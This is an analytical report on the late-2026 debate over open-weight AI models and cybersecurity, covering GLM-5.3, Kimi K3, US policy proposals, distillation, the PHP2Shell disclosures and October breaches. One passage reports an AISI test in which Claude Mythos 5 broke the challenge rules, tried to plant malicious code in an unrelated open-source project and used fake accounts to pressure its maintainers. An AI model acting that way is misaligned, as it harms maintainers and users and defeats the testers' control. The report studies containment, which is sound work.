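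Open-source advocates can answer that permanence also makes the model useful to defenders. AISI itself counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or discontinue an open model that people depend on. Anyone who had built a security tool on Fable 5 in June has seen what can happen when a provider keeps that control. But a developer that gives hospitals a copy they can keep permanently also gives up the power to take the model away from criminals.

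Another reply is that an irreversible release does most of its extra harm before the next comparable model is released. According to Ament and colleagues, the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were due to be released in early November, and early results suggested that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. On that schedule, if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would have waited about ten weeks longer for a comparable model. The marginal harm of Z.ai's decision, considered alone, is the extra harm done during those ten weeks.

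That calculation is correct for a single developer but becomes dangerous when they all act on it. If every company publishes because another is about to, each can truthfully say that it added only a few weeks of risk, but together they eliminate the delay. Z.ai's eleven-day delay was voluntary, and a rival that skipped it would gain customers. An agreement among developers could in principle lengthen the delay for everyone, but it would have to include the Chinese companies.

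In June, Tom Uren had already urged governments in Lawfare to prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 is a long way from running on an ordinary desktop and is still much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploits. But after four months of Glasswing, less than a tenth of the open-source flaws reported to maintainers had been fixed, so preparation was going slowly too.

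### Lambert's claim and the first weeks

In April, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects said the new arguments against open models rested on a prediction that an open-weight Mythos would arrive before the world's digital infrastructure was ready, and that many groups would use it to carry out attacks.

That spring Lambert also wrote in another Interconnects article that he did not expect an open-weights Mythos in 2026. The forecast proved wrong in August, at least for exploit writing. The error mattered to his case because the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was shorter than the 6 to 18 months he had called a good balance.

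By early October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for about six weeks, Lambert went further and claimed that releasing Mythos as an open model in April would have been fine. The argument was that if the pessimists had been right, the release of a comparable model should have brought a wave of attacks, and it hadn't.

September was quiet, which is some evidence for this. If GLM-5.3 had let any amateur break into any company, somebody would have noticed within weeks. The most extreme version of the prediction therefore looks wrong, and the people who made it should say so.

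It is much weaker evidence against a moderate version. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims often discover a breach months after it happens. When Lambert made his claim, GLM-5.3 had been available for less time than even the WannaCry attackers took to strike after Microsoft released its fix. Epoch did not show that the model could break a current browser until the end of October, after a good deal of paid experimentation, and a gang that made the same discovery would not have published it.

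It is also hard to know which model an attacker used. Axios reported in August that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, before the GLM-5.3 weights were public. Investigators learned only from working files they obtained that the hacker in Addis Ababa had used Claude and GPT. The developer of a closed model has logs of its use, but the records from a private copy of GLM-5.3 stay on the attacker's own machine. A lack of attacks attributed to the model in its first weeks is therefore little evidence that no one was misusing it.

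Even a reliably peaceful September would not show whether releasing Mythos openly in April would have been safe, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview in between. Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of security bugs in Firefox. An open Mythos would have found many of them still there at the beginning of April, so the delay probably did make a difference for Firefox users.

The same comparison supports Lambert on the rest of open-source software. Maintainers had fixed so few of the reported flaws by August that this software was about as vulnerable when GLM-5.3 came out as it would have been if Mythos had been released openly in April. If attackers still did little damage to it with a comparable model, then either the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic feared or something else limited the attackers, and either would also have been true in April.

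Changes in how attacks happen would be better evidence. If open models are changing criminal behaviour, the time between the publication of a fix and the first attack on unpatched machines should shrink, especially for flaws that attackers used to ignore. Small, badly defended organisations should also see more attacks that once took an expert. Both trends would also appear if criminals were getting the same help from jailbroken closed models. To tell how much of the change came from GLM-5.3, investigators would need seized computers or the tools left on victims' machines.

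## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that K3 came second and third in two general rankings of AI models and first in a ranking for web design. Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". K3 is much weaker at writing exploits than GLM-5.3, which came out a month later. But its release let American companies download a general-purpose model nearly as good as the ones they were paying for, so the argument over open weights became as much about trade as about hacking.

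### The proposals and where they stand

A week after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of "large scale distillation against U.S. models", meaning that it had trained its model on American models' answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to export to companies on that list. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration also considered an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Milder options included official security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

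Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. Sharma points out that every limit Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases. For instance, the defence budget law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

On November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion removing from American networks. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want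 companies to list the AI models in their products, and they want the government to help build American open-weight models.

Fewer people want to stop American companies from publishing weights. Uren cites an anonymous source who told Axios that the leading developers or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic, the developer most critical of open weights, wants mandatory safety testing instead of a ban. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes the same for both Chinese and American models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

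| Proposal | Main supporters | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or Entity List designation for Moonshot | Bessent | Not done by mid-October |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Considered inside the administration | Not adopted by mid-October |
| No Chinese models in federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure | Garbarino and Moolenaar | Recommended on November 20 |
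| Mandatory testing before a developer publishes weights | Anthropic, MacCarthy | No federal requirement; the secret White House framework reportedly exempts cheaper open models |
| Tighter limits on chips and on renting them abroad | Commerce Department | Interim rule issued in mid-November |
| Support for American open-weight models | Jensen Huang, Garbarino and Moolenaar | A bill was moving through Congress in September |

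The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that the September bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

### Where a government could step in

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Kimi K3's path from training to a user's computer suggests where those are.

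Moonshot needed chips to train its model. The United States controls sales of the best ones, but a Chinese company that can't buy them may be able to rent them in another country. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the aim as restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers.

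The rule came too late to affect K3, but it may delay later models. An essay in Just Security argues that such controls can cause delays but no longer determine who leads in AI. A delay would still help cybersecurity by giving defenders a head start. It may be short, however, because a developer can make a model far better at hacking without training a new one from scratch, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

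Moonshot then decided to publish. American law gives Washington little power over that decision. The Entity List can cut a company off from American suppliers, but Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3. Beijing could forbid publication, and Uren and Sharma say it is reportedly considering export controls on its companies' most advanced models.

Washington has more power over an American developer, but has barely used it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of certain closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule excluded published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule. In June, Commerce required a licence for a foreigner to chat with Fable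 5, whose weights never left Anthropic's control, even though the 2025 rule would not have required one if Anthropic had published those weights on the internet.

Commerce could write a stricter rule, but a court might strike it down. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, yet they class a requirement to get approval before releasing an open model as a prior restraint. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

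After an open-weight model is published, hosting sites distribute its files. The administration could try to make Hugging Face delete K3, but a ban at this stage would mostly stop law-abiding users. A hospital's IT department would probably give up looking for the model, while a criminal would download it from a Chinese site or get a copy from someone else.

Cloud companies are a more promising place to intervene. Large models need expensive hardware, which many users rent. Few gangs own enough high-end chips to run one, so most would have to rent from a cloud company, which could check who they are and watch for attacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also urges policymakers to look to the companies that provide access to models and to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

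So far the suppliers have done little of this, and none interrupted Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. A legal duty to monitor might change that in the United States, but an attacker could rent from a company in another country. Close monitoring would also take away the privacy that leads a bank to choose an open model.

American law can't reliably control a private copy of an open-weight model on the user's own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. Procurement rules can still keep such a model out of a federal contractor's software, which may be worthwhile if Chinese models have hidden faults. But these rules won't prevent attacks by people who aren't federal contractors.

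### What Huang, Amodei and Brockman want

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers more caution. On July 24, while Washington was considering its response to K3, Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter defending open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. By early September the letter had more than 230 signatories, according to Sharma.

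Nvidia earns money by selling chips, no matter who makes the models that run on them. A bank that runs its own copy of an open model needs chips just as OpenAI does, so the spread of open models gives Nvidia more customers and makes it less dependent on a few large ones. Sharma describes Nvidia as the only American company making governments the kind of offer Huawei once made. Nvidia helps them build national AI systems, and they end up dependent on its hardware.

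Anthropic's case for caution starts from the fact that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the concern reasonable but says that public evidence is incomplete on whether current models are dangerous enough to justify it. It says the argument depends on how close an open model's dangerous skills are to those of frontier models. Epoch's attacks on Firefox provide some of the missing evidence.

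Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells only closed models and loses money whenever a customer switches to a free one. Mandatory testing would also be easier for Anthropic than for a small developer, because Anthropic already tests its models at length.

In a July interview with Bloomberg, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). He sounded more alarmed on August 17, when he warned that open models like GLM-5.3 would add to the threat.

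OpenAI had signed Nvidia's letter a few days after it appeared, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Opposing a ban is consistent with expecting more attacks, and Brockman's two statements were about different models. But OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it loses customers to open models and sells Daybreak, which companies have more reason to buy if they expect more attacks.

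### Concentrated power

Open-source advocates often worry less about any particular model than about who will control AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, Newsroom America reports.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, makes this argument in the most detail. It argues that limiting access lets a few companies and government agencies decide who may use the strongest models and what answers they get. Officials can then use safety measures to punish a company they dislike. The essay notes that the June order followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Foreign governments that see the United States cut off access may also turn to Chinese models, which would reduce American influence.

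The essay also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairs. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. It recommends strengthening defences and supporting open models, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

The June order is good evidence that governments can misuse this power, or at least use it clumsily. The claim about money is less convincing. Anthropic paid for its own filters, and those filters didn't cause the cut to CISA's budget. The government could both restrict a few models and pay for repairs.

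Timing is a bigger problem for the essay's plan. The essay predicted on June 29 that an open model with Mythos's abilities would appear within a year. GLM-5.3 came close in less than two months. Stronger defences are clearly necessary, but they were far from ready at that point, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed.

Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters suggest. A ministry that downloads K3 can keep it forever but can't make the next version. Sharma argues that this leads to dependence, because countries that build on a Chinese model return to the same supplier for new releases, and often for the accompanying chips, cloud services and training. Countries that mix American and Chinese models, as the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models do, keep more bargaining power.

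Ministries and small companies mostly want open models for everyday work, such as translation, customer service or programming. They don't need the world's best model for writing exploits on the day it is released. This supports staged release, in which a developer starts with a closed model and widens access as it gains confidence in the model's safety. Newsroom America reports that many experts favour this approach. Removing only the dangerous skills would be better still, but a recent study found no removal method that withstands every attempt to retrain the model.

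### Who uses Chinese models, and how much they save

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much American businesses use Chinese models. The House committees found that use was already wide but hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash, which the committees examined, had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so a count of sales would miss their use of the models.

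Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Slashdot reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Kimi.

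These figures come from the companies' own records and are probably accurate, since the companies gave them to Congress. But they cover only three companies, which the committees chose knowing that they used Chinese models, so the figures can't be used to estimate what share of the economy uses such models.

Download counts don't fill this gap, because one download can serve every customer of a large company, while an automated test may download the same file hundreds of times. The 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in its first week or so show strong interest, but they don't show how many users are American or how many still run the model. Chinese models' share of all downloads would have the same weaknesses.

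Prices are easier to establish because developers publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it took the scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests both open and closed models.

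Those savings are much smaller than the factor of 50 that Mozilla's technology chief mentioned to Axios, which was an upper limit for models doing routine work. Fable 5's score includes answers from the older model that takes over when its filters block a question, so the underlying model may lead by more than two points.

Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks, and Epoch AI estimates a general gap of four months. The gap changes with each release. On September 1, the four best models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. By mid-October, all of the top eight were closed, Newsroom America reports.

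### What the closed developers could lose

No one has measured how much revenue American developers have lost to Chinese models, but it could be large. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion in July, so losing 1% of its sales would cost it about $650 million a year, roughly six times what Z.ai earned in 2025. But its revenue had grown about sevenfold since the end of 2025, while Chinese models were spreading. So far, cheap open models have not stopped customers from paying for closed ones.

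A loss to Anthropic is also not the same as a loss to the United States. When Airbnb uses a free model instead of an expensive one, it keeps the difference, and because it runs Qwen on servers in the United States, much of what it still pays may go to American companies. Moonshot gains too, partly because its open model advertises its paid service. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since K3's release, and that K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

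Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he argues, they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, people who worry about hacking might welcome the lower investment, since it would delay the next closed model that is better at hacking.

### What is known about distillation

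To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. A developer that has to hide its identity can spread the questions over many accounts.

The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts against Claude, according to Zhou. The company responded by preventing users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and by separating its models from one another more strictly.

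Anthropic can see the traffic on its own servers, so it is in a good position to know that the attempts happened. But outsiders can't check its account, and because Anthropic loses business to Chinese rivals, it benefits if people think their models are stolen. The companies behind Nvidia's letter have the opposite interest. They rejected the charge that Moonshot had based Kimi on stolen material, CEPA reports.

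The evidence on how much distillation helped is thin. Ball wrote that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation", although his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also considers distillation's effect overstated and thinks it is becoming less important as training methods change. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 fits this view, since it attributes the model's hacking ability to practice in controlled environments. Copied answers can show a model what a good exploit looks like, but it has to practice to learn whether its own exploits work.

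A proper test would train the same model with and without a rival's answers and compare the results. Without such a test, nobody can say how many months behind K3 would have been if Moonshot had not distilled anything. If it would have been several months behind, blocking distillation would lengthen the defenders' head start. Unlike a download ban, blocking distillation would also take nothing away from American users, so Anthropic's technical measures are easier to justify than most of the government's proposals, whatever the true figure is.

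### Would American limits hand the market to China?

The claim that restricting American models would give China the lead is popular with both sides of the dispute. Slashdot reports that the House chairmen want American open models so that companies don't depend on Chinese ones, and that a committee aide described a choice between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese alternatives. An analysis in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that any American restriction gives China the lead. It also rejects the opposite belief, that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

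American law hardly limited open weights when Chinese models gained their market position. The 2025 rule exempted open weights, and no one enforced it. Developers such as Anthropic kept their models closed, which protects their revenue as well as their safeguards. Sharma writes that American laboratories treat open models as "a side project". A government that wants to win back companies such as Airbnb would therefore have to make open models more attractive to build, rather than only refrain from new limits.

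A narrow limit would also do little harm in this market. Airbnb uses Qwen to answer guests and summarise calls, and an American model could do that without being able to break into Firefox. The limit would do more harm in programming, where customers want the strongest model they can get and much of the skill overlaps with hacking. Security companies would lose the most, because they need the ability that the limit would withhold.

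Customers who choose a Chinese model may be slow to return. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is still much easier than replacing Huawei's equipment, a job that has cost billions and is unfinished after six years. Sharma expects the cost of switching to rise as countries train engineers and build tools around one family of models.

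Security hawks reply that an American release adds risk whatever China does. This is true when the American model is better at hacking than anything already available. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Cyber now, criminals would gain abilities that no Chinese model could give them, and Chinese developers could study the weights. Releasing an American model no better than GLM-5.3 would add much less risk. It might help attackers a little, because different models sometimes find different flaws, but they would already have most of its abilities.

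Criminals seem to use whatever tools are available. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. No restriction on American open-weight models would have prevented that.

A reasonable compromise would be to let American developers publish any model that is no better at hacking than the best open-weight model already available. CAISI could make the comparison, since it already tests how well Chinese models can hack. American companies could then compete for almost all ordinary business without helping attackers much. They would always be slightly behind in cybersecurity. The rule would not stop open models from becoming more dangerous, because each new Chinese release would raise the limit, but it would keep American companies from raising it themselves.

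If Beijing does restrict its own best models, American developers could no longer argue that China would publish an equally dangerous model anyway. They alone would be responsible for releasing a model more dangerous than the open ones already available. Companies that had built on Qwen or Kimi would also need a new supplier, which would give an American open model that was good at ordinary work its best chance in years to win customers.

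## The vulnerabilities of October 2026

Before October, people who wanted to restrict cyber-capable models could cite test results and a few known cases of misuse. They could cite much more in the week of October 21, when the PHP project fixed two critical flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use, GitLab fixed a flaw that dated back to 2014, and several companies disclosed break-ins. Security workers soon called the month "Black October". Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, but it is much less clear how far AI was responsible for the break-ins, or which models the attackers used.

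### How researchers found the PHP flaws

Websites use PHP to build pages on their servers. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider without an account run commands on those servers. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws are in the parts of PHP that handle memory and errors. Nearly every request to a PHP website uses those parts, so the flaws were serious and hard to fix without breaking other programs.

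One of PHP's developers noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing an issue found by an outside audit. Nobody could work out how an attacker would use the flaw, and more urgent bugs took priority. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, and the team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

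Researchers then used AI to turn the theoretical problem into a working attack. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. The programme gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Calif reported its attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported it on August 24.

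Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon, according to Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026). Both are closed models. Three teams found the problem within two weeks, so a criminal group with a similar model might well have found it too.

The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. It credits the later reports with revealing the full danger, so the scan seems to have missed the problem or its importance. This fits Withers's concern that even a very strong model may miss flaws that others find.

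The fix was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff from August 11, but it still took 71 days to release. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes this team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and October, they also published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

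### How the secret got out

The researchers, PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare kept the flaws secret for more than two months while they prepared fixes and protections. They planned to publish everything on Thursday, October 22. On Tuesday, someone posted the flaws' identifiers and the planned date on Hacker News, a discussion forum, and admitted having no evidence. *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article on the unrelated security news site The Hacker News, reports that the security company watchTowr then confirmed the post was accurate. That evening PHP announced that it would release the fixes a day early.

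The Foundation said two more leaks followed. According to Silcock, the Foundation blamed Calif for a leaked video of the attack and the software company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours too soon. The leaks show a problem with coordinated secrecy. A company like Cloudflare needs to know about a flaw to prepare protections for its customers, but each organisation that knows about it can also reveal it.

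Website owners now knew about the danger but had no fix to install until Wednesday afternoon. Many, including European governments and Japanese banks, took their sites offline. These precautionary shutdowns were the most visible disruption of the week.

### When the attacks began

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fixes and three days before the forum post. Someone outside the group may therefore have already known about the flaws or found them independently. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that a network of decoy servers first recorded related activity on the morning of October 21, about five hours before the official vulnerability entries appeared.

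Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied once the fixes were public. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) On October 23, the security company Palo Alto Networks linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but it retracted the statement two days later.

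SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real target by October 26. By then, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 break-ins to decoy servers the researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an unreleased exploit that also worked on ordinary servers. A reliable attack was therefore possible, but most people trying it did not seem to have one.

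On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them. On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. By that day, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes against its decoys. Both successes came from the same address.

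So attackers broke into at least some real systems within about a week of the fix, whereas the WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after its fix. But one heavily publicised pair of flaws doesn't show a general trend, since few others would attract so many people at once.

The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on November 19, including one that existed because the October fix was inadequate. Another critical flaw had become public two days after the October release, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its fix was still pending on the morning of November 19. For nearly four weeks, attackers could study that flaw while website owners had no official fix to install.

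### GitLab and the other incidents

Programmers use GitLab to store code and work on it together, so someone who takes over a company's GitLab server may be able to steal or alter the company's software. On October 21, GitLab fixed a flaw that let an outsider run code on such a server without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and affected every version that customers had run on their own machines since 2014.

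A researcher known as joaxcar reported the GitLab flaw. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes it as the fourth serious flaw the researcher has found in the same component within a month. The article does not mention AI, so the flaw should not be counted as an AI discovery just because it appeared in the same week as PHP2Shell.

GitLab's disclosure went much better than PHP's. GitLab released the fix for seven versions at once, including four it would normally consider too old to patch, and had already updated its own hosted service. As of October 22, it knew of no attacks. But customers who had installed its critical update nine days earlier had to update again, because that update had fixed a different flaw in the same component.

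Other companies were dealing with actual intruders. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, lists several cases, of which these were among the largest:

| Target | What happened | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping companies and ports | The ransomware group n0n attacked more than 40, probably through a shared IT supplier | Ransom demands of $1.2 billion; most victims refused, and n0n leaked their data |
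| Onamae, a Japanese hosting company | A hacker put malware on more than 26,700 servers | The company shut them down within a day |
| TiDB Cloud, a database service | Hackers had access from September 9 to October 7 | They allegedly reached customer data and source code |
| Railway, a cloud provider | Hackers stole customers' encrypted settings | They probably decrypted some and obtained keys to other services |
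| LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models | Someone added malware to a release on October 21 | The malware stole passwords and keys, including keys to AI services |
| Iwai Cosmo, a Japanese stockbroker | Hackers entered its online trading system | They saw data on nearly 5,000 traders and placed orders on at least seven accounts |

Cimpanu does not report that the attackers used AI in any of these cases. The disclosures of October 21 didn't cause these attacks. The break-in at TiDB Cloud ended two weeks before the PHP disclosure, and n0n listed its shipping victims on October 12.

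Some events in the "Black October" coverage were not criminal attacks. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) includes a July test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge it couldn't solve within the rules. The model tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers into accepting it, but they refused. Like the Hugging Face breach, this is evidence about how developers and testers contain their models, and it shouldn't be counted as evidence of what criminals did with them.

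Lake also reports that a hacker deliberately misused ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing, between late September and early October. Other incidents came from human error. Silcock's list for the week includes someone who posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

### How busy the responders were

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that investigate breaches, sell security technology or insure against attacks. The companies counted different things, but most reported large increases in October, with many putting them between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

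| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025; severe ones level |
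| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Level with October 2025; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Level with October 2025 |

Guy Segal, the head of the Israeli company Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had in the first half of the year. One of them, an American company, decided to pay its ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

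The rise looks real, since so many companies in several countries reported one. But counting calls for help overstates it. A worried company may ask for an investigation and learn that nobody broke in, and a victim that Sygnia turns away will call another firm and be counted again. Judging by Rapid7's numbers, much of the growth seems to have been in minor intrusions. Sophos charged for more hours without seeing more incidents, so each one must have taken more work.

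Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, found the same thing at Palo Alto Networks, where investigations that once needed one consultant could now need five to twenty people. Staff at Armadin, another security company, spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. AI can produce a convincing but useless exploit in minutes, but a defender still has to find out that it is useless, and counts of breaches don't include that work.

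Not all of the activity began with AI. A consultant at GuidePoint told Sabin that ransomware gangs returning from their summer lull had already kept the firm very busy. Unlike a comparison with October 2025, Cisco's comparison with the rest of 2026 does not account for this seasonal pattern.

### More danger or more repair?

The PHP flaws had existed for about ten years before they were disclosed, and a spy agency could have been using them quietly for some of that time. A published fix ends that danger for everyone who installs it, but opens the patch gap for everyone else. Silcock suggests assuming, from the moment a project announces a security fix, that a working exploit may be circulating.

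Whether a disclosure makes people safer therefore depends on how soon they install the fix. A large company that updates the same afternoon is safer. A school that updates a month later is in more danger than before for that month, and a business that never updates stays in more danger.

The last group may be large. The security company Mallory counted about 1.5 million internet servers that reported their PHP version. About 884,000 of them, or 59%, reported a version that the PHP project no longer fixes. They may not all have been vulnerable, because the flaws may not affect every old version and some Linux distributions add their own fixes. But if a third of them were, the disclosure left nearly 300,000 servers with a publicly known flaw and no official fix for the version they ran.

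The number of published vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of danger or repair. The two PHP flaws already had 2026 identifiers above 109,000, which suggests a great many reports, though organisations reserve identifiers in blocks and don't use them all. A thousand flaws that most users fix within a day would be good news, and could be much less dangerous than a single flaw in equipment that nobody maintains.

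Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit but hasn't sped up defence. Yang thinks this could be temporary, because AI may eventually install urgent fixes without disrupting the website. Until then, each batch of disclosures probably increases the danger for a few weeks, then lowers it permanently, with most of the benefit going to organisations that update quickly.

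### The Binance theft

On October 29, hackers stole about $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Claims Journal. If AI made the theft possible, it was the month's most expensive harm from AI, at about five times the total n0n demanded from the shipping companies. Any estimate of what AI attacks cost in October therefore depends mainly on whether it includes this theft.

The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but that attribution does not identify the tools the group used. According to a Futurism report the same month, Binance's own investigation found that the attackers prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and later hijacking an AI tool.

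The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive who was not involved in Sygnia's work, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers exploited Binance's use of AI and may not have needed any AI of their own.

If Segal is right, restricting cyber-capable models would have done little to prevent the theft. Fake interviews are an old trick, and a state-backed group already has skilled hackers. A more useful precaution would be to limit what a company's own AI tools can do when someone else gains control of them.

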